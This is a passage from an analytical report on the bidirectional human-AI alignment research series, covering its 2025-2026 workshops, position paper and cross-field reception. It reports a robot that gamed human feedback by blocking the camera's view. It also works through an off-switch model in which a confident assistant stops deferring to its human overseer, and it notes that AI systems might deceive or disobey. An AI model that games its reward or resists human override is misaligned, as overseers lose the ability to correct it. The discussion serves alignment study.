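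Socioaffective alignment starts from nearly the same premise as bidirectional alignment, that humans and AI systems influence each other. But its definition requires only the AI system to align. A developer has to consider how a chatbot affects a user, while the user doesn't have to align with anything. So someone can accept that the influence is mutual without accepting that humans also have a duty to align.

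Hua Shen, the framework's main author, comes closest to an answer in the 2025 tutorial. In her part of the slides, she explains the work of Carroll and colleagues alongside her own framework, asks which of a person's changing preferences AI should serve, and describes people as "vulnerable to persuasion, bias, manipulation". Kirk was due to join the panel. Shen evidently takes the problem seriously, but she leaves the question open and then repeats the three challenges from the 2024 review.

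### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from individuals to institutions, arguing that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Institutions have served people partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a good substitute for people, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and people who lose influence in one area find it harder to resist losing it in another.

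Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, because it saves them time. The charity lets its AI assistant write to landlords, the landlords let theirs reply, and the council, which now gets ten times as many complaints, uses AI to sort them. But if the council's system wrongly rejects a tenant's complaint, there may be nobody at any of the three organisations who knows the case well enough to overrule it. This could happen even if a survey showed that the staff had adapted very well to AI.

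The argument is theoretical and depends on whether institutions stay responsive to people whose work they no longer need. There is some reason to think they might. Retired people supply little labour, yet many states pay them pensions, largely because they vote. But these states still depend on other people's work and taxes, so pensions show only that some groups can keep their influence. It is much less certain that elections and courts would protect a whole population whose work was no longer needed.

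Shen and colleagues cover regulation, jobs and social norms under the human side of their framework. They also call for research on how behaviour, relationships and governance change "as AI replaces traditional human skills", which assumes that the replacement will happen. Their practical proposals for people are mostly training, checking tools and dashboards, all of which help someone supervise an AI system. These measures would not give a tenant influence over a council that doesn't need to listen to her, however well she understands AI.

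### What would count as good adaptation

The review does set a standard for beliefs about AI, which is that trust in a system should match its track record. The experiment with planted false regulations would show whether the caseworker meets that standard.

For skills, the review offers topics to study but no standard. One sensible test is how well people manage without AI in situations where they may not have it. Most adults can forget long division without much harm, but a doctor who may have to do a colonoscopy without AI still needs to be able to spot a growth. Somebody at the charity should also still be able to write a letter when the system is down or the assistant is wrong.

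The review nearly provides a standard for values. In its table of alignment goals, Shen and colleagues warn that people's preferences are an unreliable guide because they adapt. A caseworker who can't get good personal letters, for example, may stop wanting them. This is a small example of the main objection to aligning humans to AI, but the review uses it only as a reason to align AI with values instead of preferences. Shen and colleagues then define values by what people morally ought to do, "as defined by individuals or society". If AI can change those definitions, it can also change the standard that should protect people.

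Without an agreed standard for values, the charity could still examine how the change came about. It could ask whether the caseworker knew that the assistant was influencing her, whether she could have refused, and whether she could still go back. Most of the people in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues would not have met the first of these conditions. The conditions rule out hidden influence but allow open persuasion, which seems right. However, a person can knowingly agree to a change that harms her or somebody else, so the charity would also have to check how the tenants were doing and ask people who don't use the assistant what they think of the letters.

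In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues still list how to measure bidirectional alignment as a question for participants. Any answer will need a record of what people thought before they started using AI. Jakesch and colleagues asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end of the study, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote. Even those recollections had shifted by 14% of a standard deviation, depending on which assistant people had used.

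## The meetings of 2025 and 2026 and the move to a position paper

After June 2024, Shen and her colleagues promoted the framework mainly at conferences. They ran two meetings in the same week of April 2025, turned the review into a position paper that autumn and planned a three-hour workshop for April 2026.

| Date | Event | Length | Size, by the organisers' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Workshop at ICLR, Singapore | One day | More than 100 submissions |
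| Between 26 April and 1 May 2025 | SIG at CHI, Yokohama | 75 minutes | More than 100 participants |
| December 2025 | Tutorial and position paper at NeurIPS | | |
| 15 April 2026 | Workshop at CHI, Barcelona | Two 90-minute sessions | 30 to 50 participants planned |

Only two people, Hua Shen and Tiffany Knearem, worked on the review, both meetings in 2025, the position paper and the 2026 workshop.

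### A day at ICLR

The ICLR workshop had fifteen organisers, six of whom had co-written the 2024 review. ICLR scheduled it from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Monday 28 April. The workshop's own page gives the start as 6 p.m. on Sunday 27 April, which is ICLR's start time converted to California time.

In their description of the workshop, Shen and colleagues call alignment an ongoing process in which people and AI systems both adapt. But most of the methods they list change only the AI. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it, interactive learning lets a model learn from people as they use it, and multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks at once. They also mention scalable post-training, which is what developers do to a model after its initial training on text, including preference training. They write that the learning techniques are meant to let AI systems "evolve in response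 to real-world changes".

This description addresses the complaint that alignment research is static better than the complaint that it is one-way. A team that retrained a chatbot every week on new ratings would fit it well, even if the team never studied how the chatbot affected the raters. Shen and colleagues include the societal implications of keeping AI aligned across diverse populations, but only near the end. The emphasis suited the audience, since another workshop that day, on reasoning and planning in language models, also advertised reinforcement learning and post-training.

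The seven keynote speakers were more varied than the description suggests. Been Kim, who works on making neural networks understandable to people, gave ICLR's *Keynote 1* (2025). Hung-yi Lee, who is known for research on speech, gave ICLR's *Keynote 3* (2025), and Dan Bohus, who is known for systems that interact with people in physical spaces, gave ICLR's *Keynote 5* (2025). The 2024 review had excluded speech and physical robots, so the workshop was broader than the review's corpus in this respect.

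Two of the speakers study people more than models. Frauke Kreuter is a survey statistician and was then president of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, according to ICLR's *Keynote 2* (2025). Her field has long dealt with a problem that also arose in the ibuprofen ratings, where answers depend on who gives them and how the researcher asks. Brad Myers was the director of Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute, according to his biography in ICLR's *Keynote 4* (2025). He later became an organiser of the CHI 2026 workshop.

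At least two speakers had worked on AI risk. Richard Ngo, who gave ICLR's *Keynote 7* (2025), has written about how training could give a model dangerous goals. Pavel Izmailov was a researcher at Anthropic, and his biography in ICLR's *Keynote 6* (2025) mentions earlier work at OpenAI on weak-to-strong generalisation. In those experiments, researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one and check whether it outperforms the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for people who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Ngo, Kreuter and Izmailov also joined Tammy Masterson for ICLR's *Panel Discussion with Experts* (2025).

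ICLR's pages list the keynote speakers but not the titles of their talks. The names are evidence of whom the organisers wanted to hear from, but not of what the speakers said about aligning humans to AI.

### How much interest was there?

In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues report more than 100 submissions to the ICLR workshop and describe the interest in both 2025 events as "overwhelming". That number was about normal for an ICLR workshop. Based on organisers' estimates, ICLR expected 3,685 submissions across its 40 workshops, or about 92 each. The organisers of a workshop on world models, held the same day, projected more than 250.

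Those figures are forecasts, and the real numbers may have been lower. A hundred papers doesn't suggest unusual demand, though it is a respectable number for a workshop with an unfamiliar name, particularly as authors could choose from 40 ICLR workshops, up from 20 the year before.

Shen and colleagues don't say how many of the papers they accepted, and ICLR's programme doesn't list them. ICLR's pages for the two poster sessions, *Poster and Coffee break* (2025) and *Poster and Coffee Break* (2025), contain no paper titles. ICLR's *Paper Award Announcement* (2025) lists four presenters (Shen, Yang Li, Joyce Chai and Antoine Bosselut) but none of the winning papers.

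The missing titles matter more than the missing total. With a list of titles, a reader could count how many papers studied people, how many recruited human participants and how many only proposed a new way to train a model. None of this can be worked out from the number of submissions.

### Other alignment meetings in Singapore

On 27 April, the day before the bidirectional workshop, ICLR hosted a separate workshop on nearly the same subject. HAIC 2025's *ICLR 2025 Workshop on Human-AI Coevolution* (2025) was about the feedback loops that arise as people and AI keep adapting to each other. Its organisers included Jacy Anthis, Dylan Asmar and Katherine Driggs-Campbell (ICLR, 2025), none of whom worked on the bidirectional series.

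HAIC 2025 had seven topics. One, "Bidirectional Learning Beyond Performance Metrics", covered how people's decisions change after long-term interaction with AI. Others covered AI's influence on social norms and on how groups reach consensus. A long-term study, such as one following the tenants' charity's caseworkers for a year, would fit these topics more clearly than it would fit the description of the bidirectional workshop.

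This workshop is probably better evidence of interest than the submission count, because its organisers must have thought the subject was worth a workshop of their own, even if they had read the 2024 review. It also makes it harder to argue that machine-learning researchers were still ignoring mutual adaptation by 2025.

The Second Workshop on Representational Alignment took place on the same day as the bidirectional workshop, so people interested in both had to choose one or split their time. Its organisers wanted to compare how humans and AI systems represent the world internally, a subject the 2024 review had mostly excluded.

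AI safety researchers had met in the city a few days earlier, on 23 April, for the *Singapore Alignment Workshop* (2025). Its programme committee included Diyi Yang, who co-wrote the 2024 review and helped organise the bidirectional workshop, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2016 paper with the paperclips and staples. The two groups therefore had some contact, but Yang's role in both workshops doesn't show that they influenced each other's research.

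### The CHI session, and the clash of dates

The CHI session had eleven authors, all of whom except Yun Huang also organised the ICLR workshop. Their CHI text is nevertheless quite different from the ICLR one. Shen and colleagues name no training methods and set three aims: to outline the emerging areas of research, to propose a "blueprint" of goals and challenges, and to establish a shared platform for experts from HCI, AI and the social sciences. Their keywords include value-centred design and the social impact of alignment.

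Some of the difference comes from the format. The organisers of a workshop that accepts papers have to tell authors what to submit, while a SIG has no papers, so its organisers describe what the group will do together. Nearly the same people wrote both texts, so the contrast is better evidence of what they expected each audience to care about than of any change in their own views.

In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues say that over 100 people attended the SIG and filled the room, and that many others who couldn't join asked for the materials. CHI looks for a large audience in a SIG, but the size also limited the discussion, since a hundred people sharing the 75 minutes equally would have had 45 seconds each to speak.

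The shared platform became a Slack channel, which had more than 250 members by the time of the proposal. The blueprint is harder to trace because Shen and colleagues report the session's attendance but none of its conclusions.

*Sociotechnical AI Governance* describes a full workshop, also planned for CHI 2025. Feng, Pang and colleagues planned a one-day meeting for about 30 people in person and 15 online, fewer than the SIG would reach. They asked for papers of up to four pages, promised two expert reviews of each, and intended to post the accepted papers on a public website, where people who missed the meeting could still read them.

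CHI ran in Yokohama from 26 April to 1 May, and the ICLR workshop took place in Singapore on the Monday of that week. The flight between the two cities takes roughly seven hours, so someone who stayed at the workshop until 6 p.m. could have reached Yokohama on Tuesday and attended the last three days of CHI. An HCI researcher who had arrived in Yokohama for the opening would have had to leave CHI partway through to attend the workshop. If the SIG was also on the Monday, nobody could have attended both the SIG and the workshop in person.

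The organisers had the same difficulty. ICLR's *Opening Remarks* (2025) and *Closing Remarks* (2025) both list Shen and Yang Li, who both co-authored the CHI session, among the speakers. The team was large enough to cover two cities, but it had set out to bring two research communities together, and the dates meant that most people would attend their own community's meeting. The conferences set those dates, so Shen and her colleagues could have avoided the clash only by waiting a year or choosing another conference.

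### From a review to an argument

The first version of the 2024 review looked like an HCI paper. Shen and colleagues used the template of the ACM, the computing society that publishes CHI's proceedings, and classified their subject entirely under human-centred computing. On 29 September 2025, they posted a fourth version whose title began with "Position" and no longer included "A Systematic Review". The position paper then appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

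The systematic review and the position paper share one record on the preprint server. A reader who follows a 2024 citation to the review now arrives at the position paper, and has to open an older version to see the text that was cited.

A comparison of the abstracts shows how the emphasis moved.

| | June 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To define and organise research on human-AI alignment | To argue that researchers should define alignment explicitly and account for both directions |
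| Papers reviewed | Over 400, from 2019 to January 2024 | Over 400, with no dates |
| The human side | A "proposed concept" | A "critical, underexplored dimension" |
| Final offer | Three challenges, with examples of possible solutions | Three challenges, with "actionable recommendations" |

The new thesis grew out of the first contribution that Shen and colleagues claimed in 2024, a set of clarified definitions. These specified whom AI should align with, what the goal of alignment is, and which values AI should align with. In the position paper, they ask the rest of the field to define its terms as well.

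Two papers discussed in the 2024 introduction show why this might help. Long Ouyang and colleagues used human feedback to train a model to follow instructions. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used public opinion polls to measure how closely language models agree with particular groups. Both count as alignment research, but a developer could improve a model by the first standard and make it worse by the second. A headline saying that a model had become "more aligned" would be useless to readers who didn't know which standard the researchers had used.

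The 2024 background section describes a simulated robot that researchers rewarded when people who watched it try to grab a ball gave positive feedback. The robot learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. It earned people's approval without doing what they wanted, so whether it counts as aligned depends on which of the two alignment means.

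The example also partly supports the two-way view. One remedy is to change the reward. Another is to give the viewers a second camera or teach them to look for this trick, which would change what the people know but not the robot's training procedure. However, alignment researchers could already describe this failure as specification gaming, without a two-way definition of alignment.

The position is that authors should say what they mean by alignment and should include aligning humans with AI. A reader can accept one part without the other. The first is hard to oppose, but the second is much more controversial, for the reasons that emerged in the dispute over adaptation. An author who adopted the definition of socioaffective alignment, for example, would accept the first part and reject the second.

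The first request may not fully resolve the complaint in the paper's abstract, where Shen and colleagues object that the field lacks a clear, shared understanding of alignment. If every author supplied a careful definition, readers could see which results were comparable, but the definitions might still differ. Agreement would need a further step, such as a standard set of terms that journals or conferences adopt.

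### The same 400 papers, almost two years later

The new abstract gives no sign that the team extended its corpus past January 2024. The count is still "over 400", and Shen and colleagues say the review examines how researchers "currently" define alignment. Unlike the 2024 abstract, the new one omits the dates, so someone who reads only the new one can't tell how old the evidence is.

The age of the corpus weakens some parts of the argument more than others. Definitions probably change slowly, and the robot with the hidden ball is as good an example in 2025 as in 2024. The claim about gaps depends much more on recent research. The experiments by Glickman and Sharot on biased judgments, the Turkish study of students who practised with a chatbot, and the Polish colonoscopy study all came out after the cut-off. Each examined how AI changes the people who use it, which is close to what Shen and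 colleagues say researchers have neglected. A few studies don't fill a gap, but Shen and colleagues should have considered them before making a claim about the literature at the end of 2025.

The author list also differs between pages. The NeurIPS page lists 21 people and omits Ziqiao Ma, Sushrita Rakshit and Rada Mihalcea, who all co-wrote the 2024 review. Microsoft's page for the paper lists 24, including all three. The difference may be clerical, since Ma stayed involved after the review as an organiser of the ICLR workshop.

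Shen also helped present a NeurIPS tutorial on human-AI alignment the day before the paper's poster session. A tutorial can reach newcomers who would never read a position paper. It was also a better place for open questions, such as the one Shen raised about which of a person's changing preferences AI should serve.

### Three hours in Barcelona

Shen and Knearem assembled a largely new team for CHI 2026. Of the eleven organisers, only Tanushree Mitra, Yang Li and the two of them had helped organise the 2025 meetings. The new members included Lama Ahmad, who leads partnerships and research at OpenAI on the risks and social impacts of AI, and Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studies AI's effects on people's psychology.

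Shen and colleagues planned four themes:

- Values. Participants would ask which human and societal values should guide alignment, and how HCI researchers could help to turn them into technical requirements. One suggested reading is Batya Friedman's 1996 article on value-sensitive design, an approach that the 2024 corpus seems to have largely missed.
- Interfaces. The question here is what helps people to steer and criticise AI while they use it. The suggested papers include the one on jury learning.
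- Evaluation. This theme covers how to measure alignment in both directions, including its effects on trust, collective well-being and the economy. The experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on opinionated writing assistants is among the examples.
- Co-evolution. Participants would discuss how people and AI have changed each other over time, with the paper by Carroll and colleagues as one of the readings.

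In the original 2024 framework, evaluation was part of the second research question, about building values into AI, and mostly meant testing a model. It now has its own theme, which includes the effects on people. Shen and colleagues also want to evaluate alignment at three levels: individuals, communities and society. This could reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss, for example if each of the charity's caseworkers were happy with the assistant but landlords had stopped reading the letters.

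The reading list is narrower than the themes. Nine of the fourteen example papers have at least one organiser as a co-author. This is normal for a workshop proposal, because organisers have to show that they know the subject, but it makes the list a poor guide to how much work other people had done.

CHI scheduled the workshop for Wednesday 15 April 2026, with one session from 14:15 to 15:45 and another from 16:30 to 18:00. In the proposal, Shen and colleagues divide the 180 minutes as follows:

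| Activity | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Welcome | 15 |
| Keynote by Lama Ahmad | 20 |
| Short talks by authors | 20 |
| Group work on concepts and solutions | 35 |
| Keynote by Elizabeth Churchill | 20 |
| Posters | 20 |
| Group work on writing a paper | 30 |
| Discussion and closing remarks | 20 |

Churchill and Knearem both have posts at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The group work takes up 65 minutes, more than either the keynotes or the authors' presentations. With twenty accepted papers, each author would have one minute for a talk.

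The writing exercise is the most unusual part of the plan. Each group would spend half an hour turning the earlier discussion into an outline or a short position piece, which its members might later develop into a full paper. Half an hour is too short to examine evidence, so the exercise would tend to produce more arguments about what researchers should do, and the bidirectional series already had plenty of those. A group would produce something more useful if it spent the time designing one experiment, such as the test with planted false regulations.

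Shen and colleagues planned for 30 to 50 people, fewer than half the number they had counted at the SIG. This was sensible, because people can talk to each other much more easily in a group of eight than in a packed room.

The workshop was one of 69 on CHI's list, and several others dealt with related problems. One, on AI agents at work, covered how workers keep their skills and how they become dependent on automation. Another, already in its second year, was about human oversight, and its organisers warned that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of safety. The organisers of a workshop on user interfaces used the phrase "bidirectional alignment" in their description, but they included Knearem and Jeffrey Bigham, who both helped write the 2024 review, so this isn't evidence that the term had spread beyond the original team.

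The proposal and the schedule are plans, and don't record who came or what they concluded. The publications that Shen and colleagues said they hoped to produce would be more useful. They planned recordings of the talks and an open-access report on the discussions. For the accepted papers, they were considering an edited volume, a special issue of a journal or online proceedings. Any of these would let readers check how many of the papers studied people, which ICLR's programme doesn't allow.

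They also promised another bidirectional workshop for machine-learning researchers, but gave neither a conference nor a date.

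## What each community conceded

A community concedes a point when its members accept, in their own venue or words, something they had neglected or resisted. Hosting a workshop or inviting a speaker is weak evidence of a concession. A signed text is better evidence, particularly if it criticises the signatories' own field. On the alignment side, AI-risk researchers and machine-learning researchers who work on preferences had different things to concede, so they need separate verdicts.

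### AI-risk problems in an HCI review

HCI researchers conceded most on subject matter, by taking up the concerns of AI-risk research. In the last of their three challenges, Shen and colleagues accept that an AI system's instrumental actions, the steps it takes towards a final goal, become riskier as it gains autonomy. They ask for "corrigible" mechanisms, which let people correct or stop a system, and for override protocols, which let an operator halt or redirect it. They also write that advanced systems may intentionally mislead or disobey people.

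They also concede that AI may do work beyond the abilities of the people checking it. After finding that most studies of collaboration treated AI as the weaker partner, they ask how people could check such work, and propose interfaces that let a group check it together. At the tenants' charity, one caseworker might check the housing law in a long legal argument while another checks the dates and a third rings the tenant. Irving and Askell asked a similar question about human judges in 2019.

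Shen and colleagues are more guarded about existential risk, which they describe as something "some hypothesize". That caution is reasonable, since the argument that AI could cause human extinction rests mostly on theory. They don't apply the same caution to deception. Their introduction is less generous to long-term alignment researchers, whose work they describe as tending to focus on a hypothetical superhuman AI that acts without human interference. They use this work as their example of the one-way view they want to correct, even though they adopt the problems that AI-risk researchers study.

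Some of the borrowed ideas also change meaning. After explaining specification gaming, Shen and colleagues say that society already faces "these issues", and list data privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents with self-driving cars. These harms are serious, but most are not examples of specification gaming. A hiring program that learns discrimination from past decisions has copied its data accurately rather than found a loophole in its objective.

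The concession largely disappeared from the shorter texts that followed. Deception, power-seeking and override mechanisms are missing from Shen and colleagues' ICLR workshop description, the abstract of their position paper, and their four themes for CHI 2026 in Barcelona. An HCI researcher who encountered the idea there could easily have missed that it once included a plan for stopping an AI system that resists its operators.

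Meredith Ringel Morris, who works at Google DeepMind and helped draft every section of the 2024 review, went further in an article of her own. In "HCI for AGI", published in the HCI magazine *Interactions* in 2025, she argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) calls for new HCI research on methods and interfaces. This counts as a concession because she was addressing her own field and treated very capable AI as something to prepare for. However, it is one person's argument, and her employer is trying to build such systems.

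The remark that HCI's voice was "notably absent" from alignment workshops is partly an admission, since HCI researchers could have proposed workshops or sent papers. Shen and colleagues support it with three examples from 2024: a NeurIPS workshop on pluralistic alignment, an ICML workshop on human feedback and an ICLR workshop on representational alignment. They don't count how many HCI researchers organised, spoke at or attended the workshops, so "absent" is their impression. On their account, HCI missed the discussion of preferences and values. All three workshops are mainly about values, feedback or how models represent the world, and none comes from the series that includes the *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, where the organisers concentrate on risks from advanced AI.

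### When would a system accept an override?

The two fields could have done much more with the concession, for example on override protocols. Shen and colleagues treat an override mainly as something to build. AI-risk researchers also ask why a capable system would let anyone use it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who devised the paperclip game, modelled this question in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, can be applied to the charity's assistant.

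The assistant has drafted a letter. It believes that sending the letter is worth 10 to the charity with probability $p$, and costs the charity 10 otherwise. If it sends the letter without asking, the expected value is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

It could instead wait for the caseworker, who either approves the letter or stops it. A stopped letter is worth 0. Suppose she makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whether the letter is good or bad. She then approves a good letter with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

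$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10p - 10e$$

Waiting is better than sending when $10p - 10e > 20p - 10$, which simplifies to $e < 1-p$. The assistant gains by accepting her decision only if her error rate is lower than its own estimated chance of being wrong.

| Assistant's confidence $p$ | Her error rate $e$ | Value of sending | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 6 | 5 |
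| 0.95 | 0.10 | 9 | 8.5 |

In the last row she is as reliable as in the first, but the assistant has become more confident and no longer benefits from waiting. That may be fine if its confidence is justified, but if it is overconfident, she loses control when she needs it. The model also assumes that the assistant wants what is good for the charity. An assistant with a different goal might resist her however well she judged letters.

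HCI researchers know how to measure $e$ and may be able to lower it with a better screen or better training. Machine-learning researchers can work on whether $p$ can be trusted. But Shen and colleagues list override protocols as a challenge in aligning AI to humans, and supervisor training as a challenge in aligning humans to AI. They don't ask how the quality of the supervisor affects whether a system should, or would, defer to her.

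### What machine-learning researchers signed

Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS conceded anything simply by giving the subject a place. The people who put their names to the texts did.

Shen and colleagues write in their ICLR description that the traditional one-way approach to alignment "is proving insufficient". The fifteen signatories include Antoine Bosselut, Joyce Chai, Furong Huang and Dawn Song, who all work mainly in machine learning or NLP. This is a clear concession because they were criticising their own field's usual practice at one of its main conferences, even if the criticism is unfair to some earlier alignment theory.

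Machine-learning researchers conceded more in the 2024 review. Chai, Zachary Lipton, Rada Mihalcea and others endorsed its finding that researchers test models automatically far more often than they ask people to judge them. They also agreed to a list of methods for assessing AI's effects on people that includes interviews and open-ended survey questions alongside statistical analysis and records of user behaviour. Accepting interviews as evidence is, at least on paper, a substantial concession for researchers who normally report benchmark scores. Shen and colleagues add that measuring effects on society takes "sufficient scale and time".

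The machine-learning authors agreed that evaluation should include people, but this committed them to little. Nobody promised to run a year-long study, and many of the methods they wanted were still meant to give quick results. The ICLR description, for example, asks for ways to evaluate alignment in real time. A developer could use such methods to learn the same day that the caseworker disliked a draft, but not to find out whether she will still be able to write one herself next year.

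The review team also seems to have kept the old division of labour, with people mostly advising on the direction closest to their own field. According to the review's statement of contributions, Chai and Lipton advised on the framework for aligning AI to humans, while Jeffrey Bigham, an HCI researcher, advised on aligning humans to AI. Such statements are short, though, and may leave out a lot of shared work.

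In their outline for the 2025 NeurIPS tutorial, Shen and the other presenters promised "a paradigm shift to human-in-the-loop AI alignment" and included psychometrics, the measurement of psychological traits. Because Shen was involved, this is better read as the series' own ambition, taught to a machine-learning audience, than as a large concession by the conference.

### Authors and organisers by field

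The people who coded papers for the review were split almost evenly, with six on the NLP and machine-learning team, five on the HCI team and one on both. The table below roughly sorts the people involved in the meetings by main field, though several could reasonably go in a neighbouring column.

| Group | Mainly HCI | Both fields | Mainly machine learning or NLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 organisers | 4 | 4 | 7 |
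| CHI 2025 authors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| CHI 2026 organisers, without Lama Ahmad | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Five of the 2025 ICLR organisers were not listed as authors on that year's CHI session by Shen and colleagues: Bosselut, Chai, Huang, Song and Ziqiao Ma. All five work mainly in machine learning or NLP. The only person added for CHI was Yun Huang, an HCI researcher. The organisers had good reason to choose people each audience would recognise, but as a result machine-learning researchers made most of their concessions in front of other machine-learning researchers.

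The people in the middle column, such as Marti Hearst and Tongshuang Wu, may matter most. They had published in both fields before the series began, so they were well placed to explain each field to the other. But they had less to concede, because they already accepted both kinds of evidence. The group of people involved was also fairly small. Elizabeth Churchill, whom Shen and colleagues thanked in 2024 for discussing their manuscript, was later a keynote speaker for the CHI 2026 workshop.

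Nobody in the table works mainly on AI risk. In the CHI 2026 proposal, Shen and colleagues list AI safety and governance among the organisers' areas of expertise, but only Ahmad's biography, of the eleven, mentions safety. She works on OpenAI's Safety Systems team and previously studied democracy and elections at Facebook. Her background is valuable for the workshop, but it is quite different from studying how a model might come to pursue the wrong goal.

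### AI-risk researchers as guests

AI-risk researchers took part, mostly as speakers. Three of the four people ICLR lists for the expert panel had a background in AI safety: Richard Ngo, Pavel Izmailov, and Tammy Masterson of the UK AI Security Institute. Ngo had presented *What Should Alignment Aim For?* (2024) at a workshop on cooperation the year before. Izmailov's ICLR biography mentions OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

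Song is the closest to an exception among the organisers. Her main fields are computer security and machine learning, but she also co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. The ICLR description, which she also signed, does not mention that concern.

The organisers wanted to hear from the three panellists, but the invitations don't show that the panellists changed their minds, and none of the three signed any of the series' texts. It would be better evidence if AI-risk researchers said, in one of their own programmes, that they need research on people.

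The UK AI Security Institute has made such a statement and backed it with funding. Through its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, it invited cognitive scientists, among others, to apply for grants, partly because scalable oversight depends on the people who do the overseeing.

The funding call probably owes little to bidirectional alignment, since the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had made nearly the same argument with Askell in 2019. Similarly, in May 2024, a month before the review, Micah Carroll and colleagues posted a paper that dropped the assumption that people's values stay fixed. Shen later taught their work in her tutorial, so in this case the bidirectional series borrowed from alignment research.

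AI-risk researchers accepted two of HCI's main points, that human judgment needs study and that people change, but they reached them while working on their own problems. This makes the points more credible, because two groups with different concerns arrived at them separately.

### What nobody gave up

Each side kept its assumption about how capable AI will become. In the introduction to the review, Shen and colleagues want people to identify risky intentions and block the resulting behaviour once a system is in use. That works if someone notices in time and the damage can be repaired. If the charity's assistant attempts 1,000 harmful actions and the caseworker stops 99% of them, ten get through. The charity can apologise for ten rude letters. AI-risk researchers worry about systems that could do irreparable damage with a single action and might hide their intentions from the person watching.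 Shen and colleagues discuss both worries near the end of the review but still rely heavily on an alert human supervisor.

The second was what counts as good evidence. HCI researchers trust what they see people do, while AI-risk researchers rely largely on theory and staged demonstrations. Machine-learning researchers still want methods that scale, a word that the ICLR description by Shen and colleagues uses twice. For example, a year of interviews with twelve caseworkers would persuade many people at CHI, but the interviews would be hard to turn into a benchmark, and an AI-risk researcher would learn little from them about a model that behaves well only when observed.

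The third was the question of whose values count, which no one had answered directly. HCI researchers ask which groups AI affects. AI-risk researchers often postpone choosing the values because they first want to know how to give a system any chosen goal reliably. In practice, developers choose the raters and write the instructions.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their table of alignment goals, where they list who should select the principles as one of the problems for values. They then name a wide range of parties AI might align with, including users, developers, technology firms and governments. That list covers both a tenant and the company that sells the letter-writing software, and a pluralistic approach doesn't settle which of them prevails when they disagree. Eighteen of the paper's 24 authors worked at universities and the other six at Google or Microsoft, so they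 were not a cross-section of the people affected.

The series therefore joined HCI with the part of machine learning and NLP that works on instructions, preferences and values. The two already shared several researchers and an interest in feedback from users. AI-risk research supplied the review with problems and the ICLR workshop with speakers, but its researchers signed almost none of the documents. They had mostly worked out for themselves what they accepted about people.

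## Did research practice change?

Citations and full workshop rooms show that researchers noticed bidirectional alignment, but not that anyone did research differently. A study designed differently because of the framework would be better evidence. At the tenants' charity, for example, researchers could record what the caseworkers wanted before they got the assistant, then spend a year tracking both the caseworkers and the developer's changes to the assistant.

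By October 2026, researchers were doing parts of this, usually over days or weeks rather than a year. Very little of that work seems to take its design from the 2024 review.

### Who cited the series

Crossref, a registry where publishers record their papers and reference lists, counted seven citations of the CHI 2025 session paper in April 2026, a year after the session. The number is modest, but Crossref misses most citations in preprints, where much of this literature first appears. The 2024 review has no Crossref count because its preprint server registers papers with a different agency. A count taken there would mix citations of the review with those of the position paper.

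Thirteen papers from 2025 and 2026 about people and AI adapting to each other give a better idea of how researchers used the framework. They come from searches for the phrase and related topics, so they can't show how common any particular use is. Five list at least one text from the series in their references, and three more use its vocabulary.

Some of these are only signs of attention. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) lists the position paper among works on how well people and AI perform together. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) lists the CHI session paper, and *DeBiasMe* (2025), about reducing bias in students' interactions with AI, lists the 2024 review.

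*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) mentions bidirectional alignment in its survey of related work. Lee and Kahng built a tool for people who write a chatbot's instructions. The tool suggests messages that the chatbot may handle badly, and the user marks the wrong answers and explains what is wrong with them. The tool then helps revise the instructions and keeps each case as a future test. In a controlled study with 16 people, participants wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets with the tool than with a baseline tool. The "co-evolution" in the title is between the instructions and the tests. Lee and Kahng cite earlier work on "criteria drift", in which people's standards change as they read a model's answers, but their own study is about improving the chatbot.

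*Frontend Diffusion* (2025) makes more use of the idea. It describes an AI system that generates websites for junior researchers and designers, and it sorts what users said in interviews under the heading "Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment". Help for new users and suggestions for better prompts count as alignment that the AI initiates, while control over details counts as alignment that the human initiates. Unlike in the review, the division depends on who starts the exchange. A suggested prompt comes from the AI, but its purpose is to get the user's wishes into the website, so under the review's definitions it would count as aligning AI to humans.

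The book chapter *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) is also organized around the framework. It covers the values and educational goals that schools and AI systems should share, then the technical, legal and evaluation measures that might achieve this. It sensibly recommends that developers build transparent systems, that teachers and students learn to challenge them, and that evaluation continue, but it does not report an evaluation itself.

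### A challenge to the trust standard

The most substantial response, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026), came in October 2026 from two researchers in Switzerland who were not on the original team. It cites the position paper only once, in its closing sentence, together with two other works. Benk and Sokol accept bidirectional alignment as a goal but criticize trust calibration, the effort to make people trust an AI system exactly as much as it deserves, which is also the 2024 review's standard for beliefs about AI.

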